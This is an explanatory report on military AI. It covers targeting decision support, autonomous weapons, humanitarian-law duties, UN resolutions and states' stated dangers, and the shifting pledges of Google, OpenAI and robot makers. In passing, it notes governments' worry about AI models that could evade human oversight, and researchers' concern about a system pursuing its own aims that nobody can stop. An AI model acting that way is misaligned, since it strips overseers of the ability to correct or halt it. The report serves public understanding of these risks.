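# How governments and technology companies have recognised the risks of military AI, and what they have done to regulate it

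## What counts as military AI, and what law already applies to it?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, whether in weapons or in the headquarters where officers study intelligence and plan attacks. For more than a decade, governments and technology companies have warned that it endangers life and liberty, and some have warned that it endangers humanity. They have responded with non-binding declarations by states, company rules for customers, contract terms, military directives, draft laws, and talks that began in 2014 under a UN convention. How much these measures change depends on which systems they cover and on what the law of war already required of the people who use them.

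### What armed forces use AI for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the Geneva Conventions mandate to protect people in armed conflict, takes a broad view of military AI. Its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject list autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The term therefore covers both software that predicts when a truck engine will fail and software that proposes which house to bomb.

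Decision-support systems, among the most widespread uses of military AI, are programs that propose targets or courses of action for a person to approve or reject. They combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals into recommendations and predictions, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. In targeting, the output can be a ranked list of people or buildings. Other programs help to choose the munition or estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Armed forces are also exploring similar software for deciding whom to detain.

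In surveillance and intelligence analysis, software can search far more footage and location data than a staff of analysts could. In cyber operations, AI tools find flaws in an enemy's software and develop ways to exploit them, while defenders use AI to detect intrusions. Planners use AI to predict an opponent's moves and to route troops and supplies. Nuclear warning and command systems include the sensors that detect an incoming attack and the channels that carry an order to launch. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises replies from 31 member states, several of which voiced concern that AI could enter these systems. The ICRC wants a complete ban on decision-support software in them.

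Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored target profile. This does not require AI. Landmines work this way, crudely, and so do some ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that uses AI to navigate is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target.

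The division matters because states have spent most of their negotiating time on autonomous weapons. A treaty could ban the worst of these weapons without covering software that recommends targets to an officer, who may have little time to think. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which a commander receives a target recommendation at 2:47 a.m. from a model supplied by a partner country. The model reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. This is formally decision support because a person approves the attack. But people under pressure tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which is known as automation bias. The ICRC warns that a person in this position can end up merely approving what the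 machine recommends.

### From remote control to full autonomy

Weapons vary in their degree of autonomy. Under remote control, a pilot steers the weapon, chooses the target and fires. At the next level, software may find and track a target, but the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. Specialists call this a "human in the loop", and it roughly matches what the US Department of Defense calls a semi-autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can veto the strike. A fully autonomous weapon does this without any human intervention after activation.

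A weapon supervised by a human operator meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today are supervised in this way.

Software updates can make the same drone more autonomous. At first, a soldier might fly a small quadcopter carrying a camera, a radio and an explosive charge into a truck by video link. An update adds image recognition, so the drone draws a box around each vehicle it sees, the soldier taps one, and the drone flies the last stretch alone. After another update, the drone chooses the target and the soldier has ten seconds to press "abort". A final update removes the chance to abort and lets the drone carry on when jamming cuts the radio. The airframe, camera and charge stay the same throughout, so an inspector could not tell the versions apart by looking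 at the drone. This is one reason outside checks on autonomous weapons are hard to design.

Just Security describes two real weapons that come close to this. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission by itself with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, so a rule limits the drone to less than it is capable of. A change in military doctrine can therefore make a weapon autonomous, just as a software update can, a point the ICRC also makes. The second weapon, the Russian V2U, has been in use since February 2025 and can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

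Even when a human approves an attack, it can be unclear what the approval covers. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm could start searching for them one by one. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the original approval would still cover those tanks.

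### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a party to a war may attack, and how. It has no chapter on AI, but it applies to every weapon and method of warfare. Three of its rules matter most here. They stand in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, set them out for the UN's disarmament research institute:

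- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Parties to a conflict must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A related rule protects anyone who is wounded, captured or surrendering.
- Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57). Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule tolerates some civilian deaths, and it turns on what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than on the final count.
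- Precautions in attack (Article 57). Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to that end. That includes verifying the target, choosing weapons that reduce the harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

All three assume that a person considers a particular target at a particular moment. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot do that, because the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when it will happen. The ICRC concludes that a commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and time in which it is active. That may be manageable against warships on the open sea, since a warship is by nature a military objective, but it is close to impossible in a city. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental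 Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A target profile that fitted the bus while it carried soldiers will still fit it after they leave. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier can surrender in seconds.

Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the number of civilians nearby depends on when and where the strike happens, which the user does not know. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require a force to choose another weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene or warn civilians before the strike.

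The rules fit a decision-support system more easily, because a person has a particular target to assess. That person keeps the legal duty and must weigh all the information reasonably available, including the software's output. The law sets no minimum time for this, and ninety seconds may sometimes be enough.

### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the protocol to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of a new weapon before its forces use it. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

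Each state reviews its own weapons, and proposals to open up the process have been modest. States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE's draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), only encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrecy.

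AI makes the legal review harder because a reviewer has to anticipate how the weapon will behave. If its software is so opaque that no user can understand, predict or explain the output, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature, and so already forbidden by existing law. Software can also change after the review. In the ICRC's view, a state must review a weapon again when a modification alters how it selects or engages targets, including when the change comes about through machine learning. The CCW GGE draft also singles out modifications that significantly affect those functions, but lists them under what states "should" do.

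The duty to review is less settled for decision-support systems. The ICRC holds that a review must cover them when they are part of a weapon or of the process for using one. Academics still debate whether a new version of the underlying model requires a new review, according to The Cove. Reviewing every version would require military lawyers to keep up with a software vendor's release schedule, but without those reviews officers may take targeting advice from a model that no lawyer has examined.

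### Why states disagree on whether this is enough

States agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree on whether it is enough. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia, the United States and others oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. There is a reasonable case for this view, since the existing rules cover any technology, and some governments told the United Nations that AI could help soldiers follow them by improving accuracy and showing more clearly where civilians are. Premature regulation might block such systems. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, supporters of a treaty reply that the core rules date from a time when only humans made the judgements they require, and that without a common instrument each country may set its own rules.

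Several of the open legal questions are older than AI. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said that the military advantage in the proportionality rule means the advantage from an attack as a whole, and the Pentagon's law of war manual takes a similar position. This hardly matters for a single missile, but for a swarm that strikes forty times in a night, it may determine whether a lawyer weighs the civilian harm from one strike against the value of one tank or of the whole operation. Opinions also differ on whether an attack begins when a soldier activates the weapon or when the weapon selects its target. The ICRC favours activation because no human assessment takes place after that.

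The deepest split is over human control. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands and controls an attack well enough to be held responsible for it. United States policy uses the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard human control and judgement as an implicit requirement of humanitarian law, while the United States regards them as useful guidance for complying with it. Russia went further in the 2025 talks and said that the compromise term, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", has no general relation to international law (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). If Austria is right, a treaty would write down a duty that every state already has, whereas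 if the United States is right, it would create a new duty binding only the states that joined.

People who say that existing law suffices can mean different things, depending on what they think it says. The claim looks strongest for a gun that shoots down missiles over open water and weakest for a weapon that seeks out and attacks people in a town. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it presents as an addition to existing law.

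### What gives a commitment force

Governments and companies have responded to the warnings with commitments that differ greatly in strength. These commitments vary in whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance and what follows a breach. The requirements depend on each text's wording, but the other three points roughly follow from its form. The forms appear here in rising order of force.

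| Form | Whom it binds | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nobody in law | Journalists, rivals, voters | Embarrassment |
| Voluntary principle | Those who endorse it, politically | Usually the endorsers themselves | Criticism from the others |
| Company policy | Customers, for as long as the company keeps the policy | The company, where it can observe the use | Loss of service |
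| Contract | The parties to it | The parties, and a court if they sue | Termination or damages |
| Military directive | One country's armed forces | The defence ministry | Discipline, or refusal to approve a weapon |
| Statute | Whoever the act names, which can include the government | Legislators, auditors, courts | Court orders, penalties, loss of funds |
| Treaty | The states that join | Other member states, and inspectors under some treaties | Claims by other states, and sometimes prosecution |

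The order is only a rough guide. A contract that lets a supplier switch off its software may restrain an army more than a treaty without inspectors does. A directive can apply to every officer in the chain of command, but the government that issued it can rewrite it. In 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Just Security.

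The duty to review new weapons is a good test of the ranking because it comes from a treaty and so belongs at the top. Additional Protocol I requires the states that joined it, which do not include the United States, to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results, so other governments will seldom learn of a breach or respond to one.

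## What dangers of military AI have governments acknowledged?

Government statements about the dangers of military AI are not legally binding, but they record what a government knew. Most states have voted at the United Nations for a list of these dangers, and will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen them. More of the list concerns wars that governments might enter unintentionally than people whom an army might watch, detain or kill by mistake.

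### The General Assembly resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands tabled the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). Its preamble lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the technology to "non-State actors", which include armed groups. It also lists possible consequences of biased data relating to gender, race and age. Civilians in wartime are mentioned only in the paragraph on benefits, where states observe that AI might help armed forces protect them. Harm to civilians is covered only by a general reference to "humanitarian" concerns.

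In the operative paragraphs, which set out what should happen next, states affirm that international law applies to military AI at every stage, encourage one another to keep studying its effects, offer developing countries voluntary help, and request a report from the Secretary-General. They do not ask any state to stop or limit any use of AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

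The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. In the earlier committee vote, only Russia and North Korea opposed it, and six countries, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, abstained, according to the United Nations. A second version passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States had not opposed the first version in committee, but it joined Russia in opposing the second (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). A third version, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, won 171 votes in committee on 30 October 2026 (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

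In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the Trump administration would reject every UN effort to "assert control over AI" and that it feared the resolution would start a global regime with power over American soldiers. It did not dispute any of the listed dangers. Iran considered the term "responsible application" too subjective and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Taken literally, Iran's wording would rule out much of what armies want AI for.

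### Danger to life

The fullest official account of how AI could kill civilians is the United Nations report of June 2025, in which Secretary-General António Guterres summarised member states' replies and added his own conclusions. States mentioned errors in selecting targets, malfunctions, and behaviour that designers did not intend. An enemy could also deliberately cause mistakes by corrupting the data a system learns from. Several states also worried about opaque systems, or "black boxes".

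Bias is a more persistent kind of error. In its reply, El Salvador attributed it to databases that are unrepresentative or contain historical data. For example, if soldiers in past operations treated most young men in one district as fighters, software trained on the records will give officers scores that rate young men from that district as more likely to be fighters. Japan was among the few governments to promise action on bias. It said its defence ministry would work to reduce bias and misuse, using the guidelines Japan had published for business as a reference.

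States disagreed more about whether faster war is good than about whether AI speeds it up. Their replies treated speed as a chief advantage of AI, but the list of concerns begins with the shrinking time for decisions. Software that sorts a day's drone footage in a minute could give a commander more time to check each target, or let them attack more targets in the same day. Many of those who attended the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States, expected the second outcome. They warned that faster decisions would leave less room for informed judgement and cause unnecessary civilian deaths, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

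Guterres went a little further than the states whose views he had collected. He wrote that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raised concerns about human control and about fighting in densely populated areas, but he did not name any army or system. In October 2023 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, had called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. They described the autonomous targeting of people by machines as a moral line that humanity must not cross.

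That deadline is about to pass. In November 2026, Guterres again asked states to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The states agreed only to develop rules by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Danger to liberty

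Governments have said much less about the dangers of surveillance. The United Nations summary of their replies lists surveillance among the things AI does well, and includes border security, counter-terrorism and the detection of "changes in public sentiment" among its useful applications. The summary lists privacy among the dangers, but in connection with the personal data that developers collect to train their models. It contains no warning that an army might use AI to follow a whole population or to profile people as suspects.

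The summary may omit military surveillance partly because the General Assembly had asked states about "international peace and security", and a government that watches its own citizens, or people under its occupation, does not obviously threaten other governments. But the omission is awkward, because a government can use the same phone records and camera footage to list people to bomb and people to arrest. A state could take every danger in the summary seriously and still see no reason to limit military surveillance.

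Dignity and accountability have received more attention. Several states said that AI could leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning, and several asked who would be responsible for an unlawful act. Guterres considered human responsibility the main challenge of military AI, and called machines with the power and discretion to take lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". In its reply, China called for respect for dignity and human rights and for treating human beings as "the ultimate subject of responsibility", but did not explain how anyone would trace a death to the officer responsible.

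Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported. His mention of freedom alongside life is unusual. He also warned that legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility. The Pope, Guterres and the ICRC can speak more bluntly than most governments partly because they have no armies that would have to give anything up.

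### Danger to humanity

States most readily describe the dangers that other states pose to them. Several feared that AI could cause unintended escalation through its speed or technical failure. For example, one side's software might misclassify a military exercise as the start of an attack and recommend a response. The other side's software would correctly classify that response as hostile and recommend its own, before officials on either side had worked out what started the exchange. Austria pointed out that machine learning makes this worse, because the people involved may not fully understand how a system works.

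Several states also foresaw an arms race. China asked all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. In its reply, China offered further talks but no limit on its own forces.

States observed that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI. Austria warned that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help malicious actors print parts for small arms or modify pathogens, and that smaller weapons programmes would be harder to detect. States do not agree on the usual remedy, export controls. Egypt objects to any that discriminate between countries, and it wants developing countries to share in the benefits of military AI.

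Some officials have spoken of a threat to humanity as a whole. The UN Security Council first took up AI in July 2023. In December 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that every delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone, and that no country should develop or use military AI in violation of humanitarian and human rights law (UN Geneva, 2024). The most explicit warnings came at a Council debate on 24 September 2025, where the invited speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Speakers warned that the misuse or weaponisation of AI could pose "an existential threat to humanity" (United Nations, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*). Guterres said that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm" (UNRIC,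 *A debate moves from fiction to reality*) and urged a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons without human control (SACPA, *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN*, 2025). The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but these warnings were made in speeches at an open debate.

In the states' replies to Guterres, "loss of control" mostly means that a commander no longer really decides who lives or dies. Many AI researchers use the phrase for a larger danger, an AI system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can stop. Governments have acknowledged that danger too, but mainly at summits on civilian AI.

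### What the AI safety summits left out

In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The signatories were worried about misuse and about systems that do not act as humans intend, and they singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to study the risks together, develop proportionate policies and meet again. The declaration does not mention armed forces, but several states later listed it among the military AI initiatives they had taken part in.

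The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, covered similar risks. Ministers warned of models that could help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They were concerned about use by terrorists and criminals rather than soldiers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, some governments made a separate declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapon systems. According to Italy, which endorsed it, these states affirmed that responsibility can never pass to a machine and committed to following humanitarian law.

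The General Assembly has similarly kept military uses out of its work on civilian AI. Its first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024 on an American initiative, applied only to non-military uses. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, hoped that the talks behind it would be a model for later talks on military use, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In November 2026, another General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft on AI governance. The draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system but also excludes military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

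Diplomats have a practical reason for the exclusion, since rivals can agree on civilian AI more easily when they don't have to negotiate over military uses. But the same general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses, and any dangers that alarm ministers at a safety summit remain when an army buys it. In his 2025 report, Guterres called the possible military use of civilian AI a growing concern and urged states to examine how the line between civilian and military AI was blurring.

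### The official case for military AI

Many governments that acknowledge these dangers also expect military AI to save lives. The replies that the United Nations collected mention greater accuracy, a clearer view of where civilians are, and robots that could dispose of unexploded bombs in place of soldiers. AI could help investigators establish how civilians died and help inspectors catch violations of arms control agreements. Better information might also calm a crisis if it showed leaders that an attack was not under way. Israel concluded that, because of the possible benefits, states should not stigmatise the technology.

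Some of these benefits, such as robots that clear bombs, are hard to dispute. The claim about accuracy is less secure, because a missile can hit the house an officer aimed at even when the officer has chosen the wrong house. The total harm also depends on how many attacks a force carries out. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and 10 hit the wrong people. If software halves the error rate but finds four times as many targets, the army will make 400 strikes and 20 will hit the wrong people. The summary of states' replies gives no figures for civilian deaths that AI has prevented or caused, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

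Governments also argue that holding back from military AI can be dangerous. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, wrote that a technological edge can make up for smaller numbers. Argentina warned against premature rules that would limit legitimate defensive technologies. If a small country gives up AI and a larger neighbour does not, the neighbour may conclude that it could invade with few losses. States that voiced concern about growing military imbalances described much the same risk.

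This is a good reason for a country to refuse to disarm alone. It is a weaker reason to reject limits that bind both sides, though it becomes somewhat stronger if neither side can check the other's software. It hardly applies to some precautions. Badly tested software endangers the army that uses it, so a duty to test it and train its operators would make sense even against an enemy that did neither.

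### Dangers named and undertakings given

| Danger | Who named it | What the speaker undertook in the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race, miscalculation, escalation, spread to armed groups | UN General Assembly, 2024 | To discuss the subject again and narrow the gaps between countries, with voluntary help for developing ones |
| Bias, misuse and escalation | Japan, 2025 | To reduce the risks, with guidelines for business as a reference |
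| A race for absolute military superiority | China, 2025 | To hold further exchanges with other countries |
| Loss of human responsibility | Guterres, 2025 | Nothing himself; he recommended a dedicated UN process |
| Machines that target people | Guterres and the ICRC, 2023 | Nothing on behalf of states; they asked for a treaty by 2026 |
| Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To study the risks, develop policies and meet again, with no mention of armed forces |
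| UN control over AI and American soldiers | United States, 2025 | To reject such control, while welcoming talks outside the UN |

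## What have technology companies acknowledged and promised?

Some technology companies have promised to stay out of certain military work altogether, which few governments have done. AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, company founders wrote to the UN about them in 2017, and Google ruled out building AI for weapons in 2018. But the companies made these promises to the public, so nobody could enforce them. Google withdrew its promise in 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once prohibited all military use of its models and now approves it case by case.

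### Warnings from researchers and founders

In July 2015, at the opening of a large AI conference, researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit set criteria. They did not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons.

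The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons would become cheap enough to spread, because unlike nuclear weapons they don't need expensive materials that are hard to get. If one major power pushed ahead with them, the signatories expected the others to follow, until the weapons reached the black market and, through it, terrorists and dictators. They also worried that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the early signatories.

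They wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons, but none of them committed to anything.

Two years later, company founders signed a letter to the states that were about to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. Fortune (2017) counted 116 signatories. They included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the heads of robot makers in China and Russia. According to the Future of Life Institute (2017), the letter was the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Until then, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban.

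In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), technology company founders said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They offered governments technical advice from their engineers and begged them to find a way to protect everyone, though the word "ban" appeared only in the press release. They also regretted that the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, due to start that week, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions.

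### Project Maven

A month after that letter, Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The contract was part of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had founded in April 2017. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work ordered a new team to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed".

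The Pentagon had millions of hours of video and too few people to watch it. Maven's software would detect objects in the footage, sort them into classes and alert an analyst. It began with 38 classes of objects that the Pentagon wanted to detect, especially in the fight against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The plan from the start was to extend the technology to other areas of defence intelligence once it had been shown to work on video.

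In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part. Google replied that the contract was only a test on unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

Google was right that Maven was not an autonomous weapon. A person reviewed what the software flagged, so neither open letter would have covered it. But it is hard to call software "non-offensive" when it supports a military campaign. If the software marks a truck and an analyst confirms it, the analyst may pass the location to an officer who orders a strike. That strike might not have happened without the software, even though the software itself did not attack anything.

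More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted the company to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, which was probably the argument most likely to persuade management.

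Gray reported that about a dozen people resigned, some over ethics and some over what they saw as a lack of transparency. More than 700 academic researchers joined a statement of support published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. In another open letter, researchers objected on grounds of surveillance as much as weapons. They said the companies seeking work from the Pentagon held personal data from people all over the world and would be using their expertise to serve one country's armed forces.

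On 7 June 2018, the head of Google Cloud confirmed in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that Google would not seek any further Maven contracts. It would fulfil the existing one because "Google Cloud honors its contracts".

### What Google ruled out in 2018

On the same day, Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven objectives and a list of applications that the company would not pursue:

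- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk of harm if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

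This was less than the staff had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles did not clearly rule out Maven, and Greene expected to finish the existing contract in a way that was consistent with them. Software that sorts video does not have injury as its principal purpose, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury is debatable. The surveillance clause was even looser, because Google did not specify which norms it meant.

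CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its principles. Google wrote the rules, interpreted them and could change them. The closest thing to an outside check was the possibility of another scandal, which depended on employees or journalists finding out about a contract.

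The Pentagon's Maven project continued after Google's staff got the company to withdraw. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long record of military contracts, took it over, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

### The pledges of 2018 and 2022

Six weeks after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute announced the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which many companies could sign. Signatories agreed that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life. They promised to take no part in developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" anyone else's work on them.

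More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries signed the pledge, along with 2,400 individuals (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Musk signed as individuals. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that AI leaders were "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect".

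Conn explained that the pledge did not apply to drones under human control, or to systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. It also does not cover decision-support systems. The signatories did not set up a body to receive complaints, agree on a penalty, or define "support". If a company sells general-purpose image recognition and an army builds it into an autonomous weapon, signatories might disagree about whether that counts as support, and nobody has the authority to decide.

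In 2022, six robot makers made a narrower promise, with slightly more detail about how they would keep it. Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics were responding to people who had publicised their own makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots. The companies pledged in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might make misuse harder.

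A company that screens its customers can refuse a sale, which is more than the 2018 signatories committed to, but it cannot stop a buyer from attaching a gun to the robot afterwards. The six companies also said they had no objection to existing technologies that states use "to defend themselves and uphold their laws". This left them free to supply armies with unarmed robots for uses such as reconnaissance, and it directed the promise mainly at private misuse. They admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

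### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was the industry's gravest warning, but it committed its signatories to less than any other. Microsoft and Google executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

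The one-sentence statement does not mention armed forces or specify who should reduce the risk or how. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the effort needed to the international cooperation that had reduced the danger of nuclear war. Governments limited their own arsenals as part of that cooperation, but the companies that signed the statement did not offer to limit what they would sell to governments.

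### Google removes its exclusions

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles and dropped the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. In place of the list, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

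Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a post that mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. It gave roughly three reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. The second was that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks, so a company no longer had to work out its rules alone. The third was the global competition for leadership in AI. Google believed that "democracies should lead" and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that when Bloomberg asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson sent a link to the post.

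The first two reasons explain little. The spread of AI makes it harder to control what customers do with it, but Google's 2018 promise covered only what it designed and deployed itself. The new frameworks could replace the old exclusions only if they also ruled out weapons, and Google did not claim that they did. The third reason, competition, bears more directly on the change, but it contrasts uncomfortably with the 2015 open letter, whose signatories wanted a ban to prevent an arms race. Google was writing about competition in AI generally, but treated it as a reason to drop a limit.

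Two American digital rights groups objected. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the new language vague, and EFF accused Google of becoming "more and more enmeshed with the military-industrial complex". EFF also listed international law and human rights among the commitments that had gone. Google did remove the exclusion based on them, but it still says it will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both. It also says it will assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks, and whether an engagement needs custom development or only widely available technology. Google makes all of these judgements itself. An employee who opposed a proposed weapons contract in 2018 could have said that the company had ruled it out, but can now only argue that the company has weighed the benefits wrongly.

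Google DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge, but Google's new principles do not forbid what DeepMind promised never to support. The post does not mention that promise.

### OpenAI's move from a ban to approvals

OpenAI had loosened its rules a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then removed the words "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. OpenAI wrote in its changelog only that it had made the policies clearer and added guidance on particular services.

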